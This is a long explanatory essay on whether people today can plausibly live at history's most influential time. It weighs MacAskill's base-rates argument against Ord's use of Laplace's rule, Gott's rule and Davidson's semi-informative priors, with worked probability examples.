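# The improbability of living near the pivotal period of AI development

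## The puzzle and the concepts it needs

Some philosophers and AI researchers hold that people alive today can shape the long-run future more than almost anyone else, past or future. Their main reason is advanced artificial intelligence (AI), which may arrive within decades and may determine the course of everything after it. Many of them also think that humanity's future could be enormously long. If both beliefs are true, nearly everyone who ever lives will live after us, yet the people making the argument happen to be among the few alive at the decisive moment. The puzzle is whether such a position is too improbable to believe in and, if it is real, what explains it.

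At least 100 billion people have lived so far, on the conservative figure used in Mogensen's *The hinge of history hypothesis* (2022). MacAskill's *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020) estimates how many might follow if humanity survives the next few centuries. Earth should stay habitable for about a billion years, so at a tenth of today's population, or about one billion people per century, 10,000 trillion people would be still to come. Settling 0.1 per cent of the Milky Way's hundred billion or so stars on the same scale would give a trillion trillion. For every person born so far, 100,000 would follow on the smaller estimate and ten trillion on the larger.

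### How the claim arose

The British philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that "the next few centuries will be the most important in human history". He gave the claim its usual name in *On What Matters* (2011), where he wrote that we live "during the hinge of history". He argued that science has changed the world faster than ever before, that we shall soon be able to transform ourselves and our successors, and that humanity will survive its most dangerous period if we act wisely for a few centuries. He went further in a 2015 talk at the Oxford Union, saying that there are probably no other intelligent beings in the observable universe, so a civilisation that might fill the galaxy for billions of years depends on us, and "we could blow it, we could end it".

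As MacAskill points out, Parfit's books assert this without arguing for it. The talk contains one argument, that one disaster, such as a large asteroid strike, can wipe out a species living on a single planet, and that the danger eases once people have spread to other planets. *Hinge of history*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists the philosopher Toby Ord and the writer Holden Karnofsky as later supporters.

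MacAskill finds two worldviews behind the claim. One is the time of perils, a limited period of unusually high extinction risk followed by lasting safety. The phrase comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who in 1994 imagined many planets on which a species discovers science and suddenly gains the power to destroy itself. Some species survive by limiting what anyone may do, and others perish. For humanity, the period would begin with nuclear weapons, continue with engineered pathogens, and end when people become wise enough to handle such technology or live on several planets. The view requires the risk to fall, because if it stayed high for ever, humanity would have no long future to protect. People must also be able to reduce the risk, or living during the period would give them no influence over that future.

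The other worldview centres on value lock-in, an event after which nobody can change the values that govern civilisation. MacAskill associates it most closely with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two early writers on the dangers of AI. As he describes their view, people build an AI system able to improve its own intelligence, each improvement makes the next one easier, and within perhaps days or weeks the system surpasses all of humanity combined. Its goals then determine what happens to every resource within reach, unless people manage to control it, in which case their preferences do. MacAskill (2019), in *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, credits the researcher Carl Shulman with a more general version, in which the pivotal moment comes when people learn to engineer the next generation's motives, whether through AI, genetic engineering or brainwashing.

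Lock-in makes the puzzle sharper than the time of perils does. MacAskill graphs the starkest reading, in which influence is flat over the whole of history except for one spike, at most a century wide, at the present. Bostrom is more guarded in the passages MacAskill quotes from *Superintelligence* (2014). He writes that human-level AI has "a fairly sizeable chance" of arriving by mid-century and that a wide range of outcomes could follow.

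Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and investor who helped create Skype, put the puzzle in terms of AI some years before MacAskill did. In *Why Now?*, a talk at the Singularity Summit, Tallinn (2012) said that someone who wins a lottery at odds of one in ten should be glad, but someone who wins at odds of one in 10^60 should conclude that they have misunderstood the rules. He then told the story of Fred, a programmer at a research institute, who hears on television that computers will soon design their own successors, that matter throughout the universe will end up as computing hardware, and that programmers will determine whether this goes well. Fred wonders, "What are the odds of finding yourself responsible for the fate of the universe?"

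Tallinn illustrated the puzzle by imagining every human experience, past and future, sorted into the lanes of a highway. A person should expect to be in a crowded lane, but Fred seems to be in one of the emptiest. By what Tallinn called extremely conservative estimates, the era after the transformation lasts at least a trillion trillion times as long as the era before it. He hypothesised that advanced civilisations might run a great many simulations of centuries like ours, which would fill Fred's lane, though he expected better hypotheses to emerge.

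### What influentialness measures

"Important" and "critical" are too vague to argue about, so MacAskill replaces them with influentialness, which is how much expected good a person at a given time can do by spending a unit of resources directly rather than investing it. Expected good is the average value of the possible results, weighted by their probabilities. MacAskill (2019) compares two periods by imagining a donor who cares chiefly about the very long run. The donor can give one extra unit of resources to a like-minded person in either period, on condition that the recipient spends it on direct work. The period the donor prefers is the more influential one.

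This differs from how much happens in a period. More may have happened in the twentieth century than in the seventeenth, but the seventeenth had about a fifth as many people, so a single altruist could perhaps have done more then. This also doesn't depend on what people actually do. Someone in 1910 who knew what Hitler would become and could have talked him out of politics would have been highly influential, even if they never spoke to him.

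Whether someone is influential depends partly on what they know. MacAskill imagines a hunter-gatherer who could shape the entire future of the human race but has no way of knowing it. He calls that moment pivotal, but he does not call the hunter-gatherer influential, because someone in that position could not turn resources into expected good. Similarly, AI could make this century pivotal, but our forecasts might be so poor, or our values so mistaken, that our money would do more good if we left it to later people who know better.

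Counting only direct spending prevents compound interest from making earlier people more influential almost automatically. If investments grow reliably, an earlier person can always invest their money and pass on a larger sum to a later one.

Mogensen finds the definition unclear in two places. The first is whose beliefs set the probabilities in "expected good". MacAskill says they are our own, yet he explains the small influence of past people by their ignorance, which matters only if their beliefs enter the calculation. Mogensen suggests using past people's beliefs to determine what they would have chosen had they tried to do the most good, and our beliefs to determine how much that choice was worth. The second is the line between direct spending and investment, for which he has no similar solution. MacAskill counts time spent increasing the number of impartial altruists as investment,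 but he seems to count lasting changes in a society's values as direct spending, and the reason for this distinction is unclear. Training new AI safety researchers falls close to the line.

### Three claims that people run together

A person's birth rank is their place in the order of everyone ever born. Ours is around 100 billion, and we are early if vastly more people follow. The claim that early people have special influence is separate, because someone could believe it of every civilisation without knowing how far along their own is. A third claim, which MacAskill calls the hinge of history claim, is that we are among the very most influential people ever, out of an astronomical number who will ever live. He suggests that "very most influential" could mean, for example, being in the top million.

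The hinge of history claim does not follow from the other two. Hunter-gatherers lived earlier than we do but, by MacAskill's measure, could do little. Even if influence peaks early, "early" can cover a long time in a history of a billion years. MacAskill thinks the most influential people may well live within the next few thousand years, but he still finds it unlikely that they are us. Parfit spoke of the next few centuries, while MacAskill tests the bolder claim about people alive now, because a donor deciding whether to spend or save needs to know whether the best moment falls within their own lifetime.

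Mogensen objects that Parfit's hinge is a time when survival is in doubt, whereas MacAskill's wording also claims that the future will be vast. That guarantees survival, so anyone who knew the claim to be true would have no reason to reduce the risk of extinction this century. MacAskill accepts that Parfit might not have called this combined claim very likely, but thinks he would have endorsed a conditional one, that if civilisation survives the next few centuries, we are among the most influential of the trillions upon trillions of people who will ever live. Since it is hard to regard extinction as nearly certain, MacAskill infers that Parfit would have given the combined claim a probability above 10 per cent.

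### Priors, evidence and random samples

A prior is the probability someone gives to a claim before considering a particular piece of evidence. One of MacAskill's examples is being among the 100 funniest people in Scotland. Someone who knows only that they are one of 5.4 million Scots would have a prior of 100 in 5.4 million, or 1 in 54,000.

A Bayes factor measures the strength of evidence: how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a talent scout picks out all 100 of the funniest Scots and, by mistake, one in every hundred of the rest. Being picked then has a Bayes factor of 100. Multiplying the prior odds by this factor gives the new odds, and the chance rises from 1 in 54,000 to about 1 in 540. The evidence is strong and the claim remains improbable. (Readers who go to MacAskill's chapter should know that the formula in its footnote is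 for the odds after the evidence, though his figures follow the ordinary definition.)

Setting priors about one's own place in the world requires a special rule. The most common is Bostrom's self-sampling assumption, on which one should reason as if drawn at random from all the observers in one's reference class. If *m* of the *n* observers in the class have some property, one's prior probability of having it should be *m*/*n*. Mogensen gives the example of a party whose host admires 4 of the 20 guests. A guest who knows only this should be 20 per cent confident of being admired, and 5 per cent confident of being the guest whom the host admires most.

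The reference class is the set of observers from which one treats oneself as drawn, and the rule gives no answer until someone has chosen that set. If it also includes 20 waiters whom the host does not admire, the 20 per cent drops to 10. The choice is harder for the hinge of history, because the class might contain every human who will ever live, and might also include digital minds or, as in Tallinn's talk, people inside simulations.

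The unit of counting matters just as much. In *The Temporal Copernican Principle*, the essayist deBoer compares a 100-year life with 300,000 years of human existence and asks why that life should include the most important period. It covers 0.03 per cent of the total (deBoer prints .33, misplacing the decimal point by one place). If we count people instead of years, those now alive make up nearly 8 per cent of everyone who has ever lived, using Mogensen's figures of 7.7 billion people in the current generation and 100 billion ever. Both comparisons leave out the future, so they make living in the most important period seem far less improbable than MacAskill's does, which includes everyone still to come.

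Self-sampling applies within a world whose population we take as given. Under the self-indication assumption, a person's own existence is evidence about which world is actual, and it favours hypotheses in proportion to the number of observers that exist on them. Suppose a host tosses a fair coin to decide whether to invite 20 or 200 guests, drawn by lot from the whole town. Anyone who receives an invitation should think the large party ten times as likely as the small one, because they were ten times as likely to be drawn for it. Under the self-indication assumption, existing is evidence in the same way as receiving the invitation. Under self-sampling alone, it is not, and the odds stay even. The analogy is open to doubt because no one knows of a pool of possible people from which actual people are drawn.

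According to the reference entry *Self-Indication Assumption*, Dennis Dieks designed the principle in 1992 to rebut the doomsday argument, which treats our birth rank as evidence that relatively few people will live after us. The entry also notes that Bostrom used the name a little differently and described what others now call self-indication as the combination of the two assumptions. MacAskill accepts both assumptions and argues that the puzzle about influence remains either way. Even someone who is sure that a trillion trillion people will live still has to ask how likely it is that the most influential of them are alive now.

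Anyone to whom the world looks as it did to Parfit, or to Fred, has a handful of answers to choose from:

- Our reasoning is faulty, and we only seem to be in a special position.
- Early people lack special influence, so being early does not make us important.
- We are not really early, either because few people will live after us or because we are inside a simulation that a later civilisation runs.
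- We are early and influential, and we are lucky. Somebody has to live near the start of a long history.
- There is nothing to explain, for instance because nobody ever drew us at random from all the people in history.

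## The view that we are probably mistaken about our importance

Someone who concludes that they live at the pivotal moment of all history may be mistaken. MacAskill thinks this is the most likely explanation, mainly because of what he calls the base rates argument. A base rate is how common a feature is in a whole population. He argues that hardly anyone in a vast history can be among the most influential people, that bad reasoning could easily make people think they are, and that the evidence for our own importance is too weak to outweigh these two points.

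### How low the prior is

On the self-sampling assumption, before you know anything about yourself, you are equally likely to be any of the *n* people who ever live. Your prior probability of being among the *m* most influential is therefore *m*/*n*, by the same calculation as for the guests at Mogensen's party.

MacAskill sets *m* at a million. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, the prior probability of being among the million most influential is one in a million trillion. He compares this to dealing three royal flushes in a row from a well-shuffled pack, though that is roughly four times likelier, at about 1 in 270,000 trillion. If only a hundred trillion people are to come, the prior is one in 100 million, about the chance of winning a lottery. If humanity never leaves Earth, 10,000 trillion people might live, which gives a prior of one in ten billion. The prior would be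 far lower than any of these if we settled some of the eight billion other galaxies that he thinks we could reach.

The argument depends little on the choice of a million for *m*. If we ask instead whether everyone now alive, about eight billion people, belongs to the most influential group of that size, the prior is still only 1 in 125 trillion in a future of a trillion trillion people.

The hinge of history claim is that history will be vast and that we are near the top of it in importance. The probability that both parts are true can't exceed the probability of the second given the first. The combined claim therefore stays improbable however likely a vast future is, so the argument needs no estimate of the risk of extinction.

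In the first version of the argument, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, MacAskill asked about centuries rather than people. He supposed a 0.01 per cent chance that civilisation would last a trillion years, or ten billion centuries, which gives an expected one million future centuries. He therefore set the prior probability that ours is the most influential century at 1 in a million. Because the last centuries have little future left to affect, he then spread the probability over only the first tenth of the total, which raised the prior to 1 in 100,000.

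In March 2020 he added a note to the essay saying he had misstated the prior. The problem is that the average of a million centuries matches none of the futures in the calculation. Nearly all the probability lies on much shorter futures, and the long one lasts ten thousand times the average. If the short futures each lasted a thousand centuries, for example, the chance that ours is the most influential century would be close to 1 in 1,000. The corrected prior is 1/*n*, given that civilisation lasts *n* centuries. For ten billion centuries, that is 1 in ten billion, 100,000 times lower than the figure he had used.

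Toby Ord would use a prior that gives early people a larger share of the probability. MacAskill replies that any advantage early people have should be treated as evidence for updating the prior, rather than built into it.

### Why a low prior is not enough

A shuffled pack of 52 cards can be in about 10^68 different orders, so the prior probability of any particular order is about one in 10^68, far lower than any of the priors above. Yet nobody who looks at the cards doubts which order they are in. MacAskill uses this example to show that improbability alone can't refute a claim, because evidence that is rarely misleading can easily overcome a tiny prior.

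Now suppose the cards come out in perfect order, from the two to the ace of clubs, then the two to the ace of diamonds, and so on. If someone shuffled the pack, the probability of this order is the same one in 10^68. But you would strongly suspect that nobody had shuffled it, because an unshuffled pack could easily be in perfect order. Even if you had been 99.9999 per cent sure of the shuffle, the remaining one-in-a-million chance that it never happened is vastly greater than one in 10^68. A jumbled order gives you no such reason for suspicion, because that particular order would be no more likely if nobody had shuffled the pack.

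MacAskill calls a claim fishy when, like the perfect order, it is improbable and some rival hypothesis that is not wildly improbable would make the claim fairly likely to seem true. He cites the philosopher Paul Horwich, who discussed the idea in *Probability and Evidence* (1982) but wrote of "surprising" events rather than fishy claims.

MacAskill's 2019 essay compares the belief that ours is the most influential century with the belief that it is the 1,047th most influential. The two start out equally improbable. But people don't commonly mistake their own century for the 1,047th most influential, so someone who reached that conclusion would have less reason to distrust their reasoning than someone who concluded that ours ranks first.

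MacAskill writes the comparison as an inequality, which runs as follows if "seems pivotal" stands for its seeming to us that we live at the hinge of history:

P(reasoning poorly) × P(seems pivotal | reasoning poorly) ≫ P(reasoning correctly) × P(seems pivotal | reasoning correctly)

Here P means "the probability of", the vertical bar means "given", and ≫ means "is far greater than". Each side multiplies the initial probability of a hypothesis by the probability of what we now observe if that hypothesis is true. By Bayes' theorem, the hypothesis with the larger product is more probable given the observation.

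He doesn't give numbers for the terms, but invented ones show how the inequality works. Suppose you are 99 per cent sure that you reason well about this, and that even a poor reasoner has a 1 in 100 chance of making this particular mistake. The left side is then 1 in 100 times 1 in 100, or 1 in 10,000. If good reasoners think their time is pivotal only when it is, the right side is about equal to the prior, which is 1 in 100 million in the future of a hundred trillion people. You are therefore about 10,000 times more likely to be mistaken than right. To make the two equally likely, you would need to be 99.9999 per cent sure of your reasoning.

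The comparison with cards is imperfect, though. When the pack comes out in perfect order, we still believe that the cards are in order, but we stop believing that someone shuffled them. By the same reasoning, we would still believe that we live at a pivotal time, but stop believing that our place in history is like a random draw. MacAskill instead rejects the claim that we live at a pivotal time. To justify this, he needs to show that we judge the importance of our own time much less reliably than we read playing cards.

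### Why the mistake would be easy to make

MacAskill suggests two biases that could make us overestimate our importance. The first is salience. We see the importance of current events more easily than that of future events, which will involve technologies and institutions nobody has thought of yet. To a lesser extent, we overlook the importance of past events because we take their results for granted. The second is confirmation bias, the tendency to collect arguments for a conclusion one already holds. People who want the world to do more about extinction risk would benefit if others thought the risk was high, even if it were low, so they may overstate it without realising. MacAskill includes himself and Parfit among them.

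His example of salience is Li Si, a philosopher of the Qin dynasty, who urged his ruler to destroy the feudal lords and unify the world. Li Si called this "the one moment in 10,000 ages" and warned that the chance would never return if the ruler let it slip. Qin did unify China, in 221 BC, so Li Si was right about the opportunity, but he now seems to have exaggerated its importance relative to all other moments. He was also trying to make a ruler act quickly, which gave him a reason to exaggerate.

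In his 2019 essay, MacAskill gives our track record as a third reason for doubt. He thinks people have often overestimated the dangers of new technologies, such as nuclear power, trains, bicycles, genetically modified crops and many modern drugs. He admits that these are anecdotes and says he would love to see a thorough study of how often people overreact and underreact. His examples are all overreactions, but people also underreacted to asbestos and leaded petrol, so we would need such a study to tell which error is more common.

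Most of the mistakes that poor reasoners can make would not lead them to think that they live at the most important time in history. These biases make that mistake more likely than others, which raises the second term on the left of the inequality. However, confirmation bias does this mainly for campaigners. It gives us less reason to distrust someone who reaches the same conclusion reluctantly, such as an AI developer who would prefer to hear that the technology is safe. Salience affects everyone, so it supports his argument better than confirmation bias does.

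MacAskill dislikes dismissing an argument because the people making it may be biased. He concludes instead that long-range forecasting is so difficult that we should be cautious about moving far from the prior.

### How strong the evidence would have to be

Someone could accept everything so far and still think the evidence for our importance is strong enough to overcome the prior. The table gives the Bayes factor they would need to reach a probability of 1 in 10, the level MacAskill treats as significant.

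| People still to come | Prior of being among the million most influential | Bayes factor needed to reach 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| A hundred trillion | 1 in 100 million | About 11 million |
| 10,000 trillion | 1 in 10 billion | About 1.1 billion |
| A trillion trillion | 1 in a million trillion | About 110,000 trillion |

MacAskill rounds the first of these factors to 10 million. The formula in his footnote would give 1 to 9 in every row, and it matches the ordinary definition only when the prior odds are even.

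For comparison, he says that a randomised controlled trial with a p-value of 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance, has a Bayes factor of about 3 under reasonable assumptions. Statisticians call a factor of 100 "decisive". The evidence for our importance would have to be about three million times as strong as the trial's, but it consists of informal arguments. In his view, these arguments do not use data or well-understood mechanisms, they seldom extrapolate from trends, and few outside critics have examined them closely.

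Bayes factors multiply when pieces of evidence are independent, so the target is easier to reach than "three million times" suggests. Fifteen independent trials of that kind that all agreed would give a combined factor of about 14 million. But arguments about the distant future often share assumptions, and a mistake in one of those assumptions would weaken all the arguments that rely on it. MacAskill was also describing the evidence available when he wrote. Whether the evidence about AI is stronger today is a separate question from how low the prior should be.

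The 2019 essay also has a calculation that avoids judging the arguments one by one. MacAskill supposes that if we live at the most influential time, we would certainly see apparent evidence of it, and that if we do not, the chance of seeing such evidence is 1 in 100. The ratio of these probabilities is a Bayes factor of 100. Multiplying the prior odds by this factor raises the probability from 1 in 100,000 to only about 1 in 1,000.

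The false alarm rate is the share of past centuries in which people had strong-seeming evidence that they lived at the pivotal time. One such century out of the 100 in the past 10,000 years would give a rate of 1 per cent. MacAskill thinks this estimate is conservative. His candidates include the lifetimes of Moses, Buddha, Christ and Mohammed, the Reformation, the colonial period, the start of the industrial revolution and the two world wars. If there were ten such centuries, the Bayes factor would fall to 10 and the probability would rise to only about 1 in 10,000.

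It is hard to say which centuries should count. MacAskill adds that people in those periods might have seen such evidence "had they thought about it", so most of the false alarms are hypothetical. He also quotes John Adams, the second US president, as writing that America's new institutions "will not wholly wear out for thousands of years" and that a wrong start would be almost impossible to correct. MacAskill mentions Adams as a possible exception to the rule that people at influential moments did not realise it, though Adams could also have been exaggerating the importance of his own time.

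The true rate might also be lower than 1 per cent, for two reasons. First, the record covers only 100 centuries, so the lowest rate above zero it can show is 1 per cent. The limit of 100 on the Bayes factor therefore comes partly from the shortness of history. Second, and more seriously, the calculation depends on the rate for all non-pivotal centuries, and in a vast history nearly all of those are still to come. People in a civilisation spread across many stars might hardly ever think their own century would decide everything. If so, the overall rate could be far below 1 per cent, and the evidence we see would be much stronger than he calculates.

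MacAskill says that three features distinguishing our time from the distant future should together substantially raise the probability that ours is the most influential time: we live early in history, on one planet, and during unusually fast economic and technological growth. He puts this probability between 0.1 and 1 per cent, though he describes the range as "very made-up and very unstable". He adds that many people he knows who share his concern for the long-run future would say more than 30 per cent.

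Moving from 1 in 100,000 to his final range requires a Bayes factor of between 100 and about 1,000, and moving there from the corrected prior of 1 in ten billion requires at least ten million. We plainly live on one planet, but the step from that fact to our having special influence is as informal as the arguments he distrusts, so he can't consistently hold that informal reasoning is always too weak to justify updates this large. After this update, he disagrees with the believers much less than the prior suggests. A Bayes factor of about 40 would move someone from 1 per cent to 30 per cent, and one of about 430 would move them there from 0.1 per cent.

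### Is influence a fair property to pick?

In the online debate that followed MacAskill's essay, readers also questioned his choice of property. A far-reaching theory about AI has many implications, including how fast machines will improve, who will control them, how the economy will change and how much influence people have today. A critic can pick the least probable of these and cite it as evidence against the theory. If a true theory had 100 independent implications, each with a 1 per cent chance of looking wildly improbable, the critic would have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one that did. Real implications overlap, so the figure is only an illustration, but it shows why one improbable implication may be weak evidence against a theory.

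MacAskill chose the claim that we are among the most influential people ever because it bears on whether altruists should spend their resources now or save them. He also points out that some theories require this claim. Anyone who holds the Bostrom and Yudkowsky view of lock-in and expects superhuman AI soon has to accept it, not just the milder claim that we are very influential. The milder claim is also improbable on his way of setting priors. As he notes in the 2019 essay, being in one of the ten most influential centuries is only ten times as likely beforehand as being in the single most influential one.

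This reply is correct as far as it goes, because a theory can't be more probable than something it entails, however the critic came to choose that implication. But the reply works only if the probability of the implication is right, and *m*/*n* is right only for someone who knows nothing about where they are in history. If the future is vast, the same rule makes it extremely improbable that we live on the only inhabited planet, which seems to be true, or during the fastest economic growth ever, which may well be true. If the rule covers every animal on Earth, it even makes it extremely improbable that you are a human rather than an insect, although you can easily see that you are human. A critic who searches for properties with a low *m*/*n* is bound to find some that we have.

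The objection is therefore strongest against anyone who treats *m*/*n* as a final verdict, which MacAskill does not. He compares us with everyone who will ever live, but concedes that a donor needs to compare the present only with times to which they could pass on their money, perhaps the next thousand years. He calls the claim that we are among the most influential people of that period "much more plausible a priori", though he still thinks it unlikely.

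A related objection is that people do not choose at random which questions to ask about themselves. Someone who wonders whether they are among the 100 funniest people in Scotland is more likely to be a comedian than a randomly chosen Scot. If all of the 100 funniest people wonder about this, but only one in a thousand other Scots do, then wondering has a Bayes factor of 1,000 and raises the probability of being one of them from 1 in 54,000 to about 1 in 55. If the same rates held for influence, asking whether we live at a pivotal time would raise a prior of 1 in 100 million to about 1 in 100,000.

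MacAskill insists on the same rule for "most influential" as for "funniest" or "most beautiful", and he could accept that asking whether we are the most influential people is some evidence that we are. It is probably weaker evidence about influence than about humour. Comedians wonder how funny they are because audiences laugh at their jokes, but nobody can observe their own effect on the next billion years. Most people who now ask whether they live at a pivotal time do so because they have heard arguments about AI or extinction. If we have already counted those arguments as evidence, counting the question too would count them twice. People also ask it in ordinary times, because their own time is the one they know best.

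## The view that the pivotal moment was always likely to come early

A prior of *m*/*n* gives everyone in history the same chance of being among the most influential. In a reply to MacAskill's 2019 essay, Toby Ord argued that earlier people should get a higher chance, because the events that would make a period pivotal can happen only once. Humanity can't go extinct twice, for example, and no generation can lock in its values if an earlier one has already fixed them permanently. The later a century comes, the more likely it is that such an event has already happened.

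Carl Shulman argued along similar lines in the same debate. In the interview *Will MacAskill on the moral case against ever leaving the house* (Wiblin and Harris, 2020), MacAskill discusses both replies with the host, Robert Wiblin. Wiblin illustrates Shulman's point by supposing that each century has something like a 1 in 10,000 chance of deciding the whole future. The event then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of falling in the first century, but it can fall in the millionth only if it didn't happen in any earlier century, which has a probability of about 1 in 10^43. More than 99 per cent of the probability lies in the first 50,000 centuries, a tiny part of a history of ten billion centuries.

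That calculation treats the chance per century as known, but nobody knows it. Ord proposes a way to set a prior without knowing that chance.

### Laplace's rule and the Jeffreys prior

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen every day so far. Davidson explains in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* that Laplace assumed the chance is the same each day but unknown, and that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely before any sunrise is observed.

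The same reasoning works for an event that has never happened. Let *h* be the unknown chance that the event happens in any one period, given that it has not happened yet. The probability of *n* quiet periods in a row is (1 − *h*)^*n*. Averaged over all values of *h* from 0 to 1, this comes to 1/(*n* + 1), and the probability of *n* + 1 quiet periods comes to 1/(*n* + 2). Dividing 1/(*n* + 2) by 1/(*n* + 1) gives the chance that one more quiet period follows the first *n*, which is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). The rest is the chance that the event happens next:

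P(event in the next period | *n* quiet periods) = 1/(*n* + 2)

Someone in the first period should therefore put the chance at 1/2. The figure falls with each period that passes without the event, to 1/3, then 1/4, and so on. MacAskill describes the rule as pretending that, before we began, we had already seen the event happen once and fail to happen once.

Ord also suggested the Jeffreys prior, which counts half an observation of each kind. It weights each value of *h* in proportion to 1/√(*h*(1 − *h*)), so values near 0 and 1 get more weight than those in the middle. The chance for the next period becomes 1/(2*n* + 2). Statisticians like this prior because it gives the same answer whether they express their ignorance in terms of *h* or some function of *h*.

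*Homo sapiens* has existed for roughly 2,000 centuries. If none of them contained the pivotal event, the chance that this century does is about 1 in 2,000 by Laplace's rule and 1 in 4,000 by the Jeffreys prior. If the future lasts ten billion centuries, MacAskill's corrected prior for a century is 1 in ten billion, which is five million times lower than the figure from Laplace's rule.

The chance per period falls roughly as 1/*n*, which spreads the event over orders of magnitude rather than over years. After 2,000 quiet centuries, Laplace's rule gives a 90 per cent chance that the event comes before the 20,000th. If it still has not come by then, the chance that it comes before the 200,000th is again 90 per cent. Each tenfold stretch of time gets the same chance, provided that the event has not happened before the stretch begins. (The Jeffreys prior also treats them alike, but gives each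 a chance of 68 per cent.)

Measured in calendar years, the event is early compared with a billion-year future but not particularly close to us. Laplace's rule gives an even chance that it is more than 200,000 years away.

### Counting lives instead of centuries

A century with a few million people has fewer occasions for a pivotal event than a century with several billion, which is a reason to measure time by the number of people who have lived. If each period is five billion lives, the 100 billion people so far make 20 periods without a pivotal event, and the chance that the next period contains one is 1 in 22 by Laplace's rule and 1 in 42 by the Jeffreys prior. If each period is instead 7.7 billion lives, Mogensen's figure for the current generation, there have been only 13 periods, and the chances rise to 1 in 15 and 1 in 28.

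The wait for the event is also much shorter in years. Laplace's rule now gives it an even chance of happening within the next 100 billion lives, which would take less than 800 years at about 130 million births a year. That is not far from Parfit's "next few centuries".

MacAskill told Wiblin that he had expected to disagree with people like Ord about the strength of the evidence, but found that they disagreed about the prior instead. Their priors differ greatly. Someone who starts with a prior of 1 in 20 needs a Bayes factor of only about 20 to reach even odds that the pivotal event falls in our time. Three independent medical trials of the kind MacAskill mentions, each with a factor of 3, would give a combined factor of 27.

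### Gott's rule for durations

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott III derived nearly the same formula in 1993 in a different way. He assumed that we observe a thing at a random moment of its existence. If so, there is a 50 per cent chance that we are in the first half, in which case it will last at least as long as it already has. In general, the chance that its remaining lifetime is at least *Y* times its present age is 1/(1 + *Y*). After many quiet periods, Laplace's rule gives the same answer for how long the quiet will last.

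Applied this way, Gott's reasoning treats us as a random sample from the time before the pivotal event, whereas MacAskill treats us as a random sample from all of history. Much of the disagreement is about which of these periods we should sample from.

The physicist Carlton Caves, in *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008), argues that both of the usual derivations of Gott's rule are flawed and that nothing justifies applying the rule indiscriminately. One of his examples is Gott's prediction about the Chicago White Sox, a baseball team that had not won the World Series since 1917. In 1996 Gott gave a 95 per cent chance that they would next win between 1999 and 5077. They won in 2005, but this proves little, because anyone could have named a range that wide.

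In an earlier paper with the same main title, *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, Caves shows that Gott's rule amounts to giving a thing of age *T* a death rate of 1/*T*, so the longer it has lasted, the safer it becomes. Many things don't follow this pattern. Few people die in their first decades and nearly everyone dies within a century, yet Gott's rule would give an 80-year-old an even chance of reaching 160. Caves argues that the prior should include anything we know about the time scale on which a thing fails.

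This criticism also applies to Ord's use of Laplace's rule. Until recently, nobody had the means to lock in values permanently. Wiblin points out that each generation used to pass on its values imperfectly, that writing made values more durable, and that AI agents might one day copy their values exactly. If the danger rises with technology, a long past without lock-in is weak evidence of safety, and a rule that assumes a constant hazard could underestimate the risk this century as easily as overestimate it.

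### When to start counting

MacAskill's first objection is that, under Laplace's rule, the probability of the same event this century changes with the date from which we start counting. He contrasts this with asking how likely he is to be the most beautiful human or the most beautiful mammal, where the answers differ because the questions differ.

| The count begins with | Quiet record | Chance in the next century, by Laplace's rule |
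|---|---|---|
| The first life, about 4 billion years ago | 40 million centuries | 1 in 40 million |
| *Homo sapiens* | 2,000 centuries | 1 in 2,000 |
| Farming | 100 centuries | 1 in 100 |
| AI research, in 1956 | 70 years | 58 per cent |

Counting lives instead of centuries removes some of this variation. Moving the origin of our species back by 100,000 years adds 1,000 centuries to the record but comparatively few people, because populations were very small for a long time. This helps only if we count humans alone, since including other animals makes the number of lives enormous.

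We can also choose the start date on principle: the count should begin when the event becomes significantly more likely than before. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* gives the example of the Gherkin, a London tower completed in 2003. After it had stood for 19 years, the rule gave a 1 in 21 chance that it would collapse in the next year. We wouldn't count the years before 2003, because the building couldn't collapse before it existed.

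On that principle, the prior for a lock-in through AI should come from the bottom row of the table rather than the second. But choosing that row assumes that AI could lock in values, which is much of what believers in a pivotal century are trying to show. A prior that depends on this assumption is not independent of their evidence, so anyone who uses it should not count the same considerations again.

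### The first person's chance

Under Laplace's rule, the first person would be 50 per cent confident that the event will happen in their lifetime. MacAskill objected that, by the same rule, the first human should have been 50 per cent confident of being the strongest person who would ever live. The example of strength raises a separate problem, discussed below, but 50 per cent is far too high even for events. Davidson calls this the main problem with the rule. He applies the rule to the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human), counting from 1956 and using what people knew at the end of 2020. The rule gives a 20 per cent chance of arrival by 2036, compared with his own central estimate of 8 per cent.

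He solves the problem by letting the user choose *f*, the chance of success in the first period. In the simplest version, the chance of success in the next period after *n* quiet ones is 1/(*n* + 1/*f*), and setting *f* to 1/2 gives Laplace's rule again. The choice of *f* matters more when the record is short. After only 70 quiet years of AI research, lowering *f* from 1/2 to 1/300 per year cuts the chance of success within the next hundred years from 58 to 21 per cent.

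After 100 billion lives without the pivotal event, by contrast, *f* makes little difference unless it is extremely small. Suppose the first human had only a one in a billion chance of causing the event. The chance that it happens within the next five billion lives is still about 1 in 21. Ord therefore needs only a figure well above 1 in 100 billion, rather than the 50 per cent that MacAskill finds absurd.

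Suppose *f* is one in a trillion trillion, the chance of picking one particular person at random from MacAskill's larger future. The next person's chance is then about the same, because 100 billion lives without a pivotal moment barely change so small a number. Davidson's formula can therefore reproduce either man's answer. They disagree about how likely the first human was to be pivotal, and neither has evidence on this.

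### Many lock-ins, and a suspiciously quiet past

MacAskill also objected that we could apply the rule separately to many kinds of lock-in. A permanent world government, a machine with fixed goals and a religion that nobody can leave might each have a 1 in 22 chance of arising in our time. With ten independent kinds, the chance of at least one would be 37 per cent, and more kinds would raise it further.

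One answer is to apply the rule once, to the first lock-in of any kind, which brings the figure back to 1 in 22. The rule does not determine which way of counting is right. As MacAskill describes it, each use of the rule adds one imaginary occurrence to the record, so applying it separately to ten kinds of lock-in adds ten. To keep the total the same, a single imaginary occurrence would have to be split among the ten kinds.

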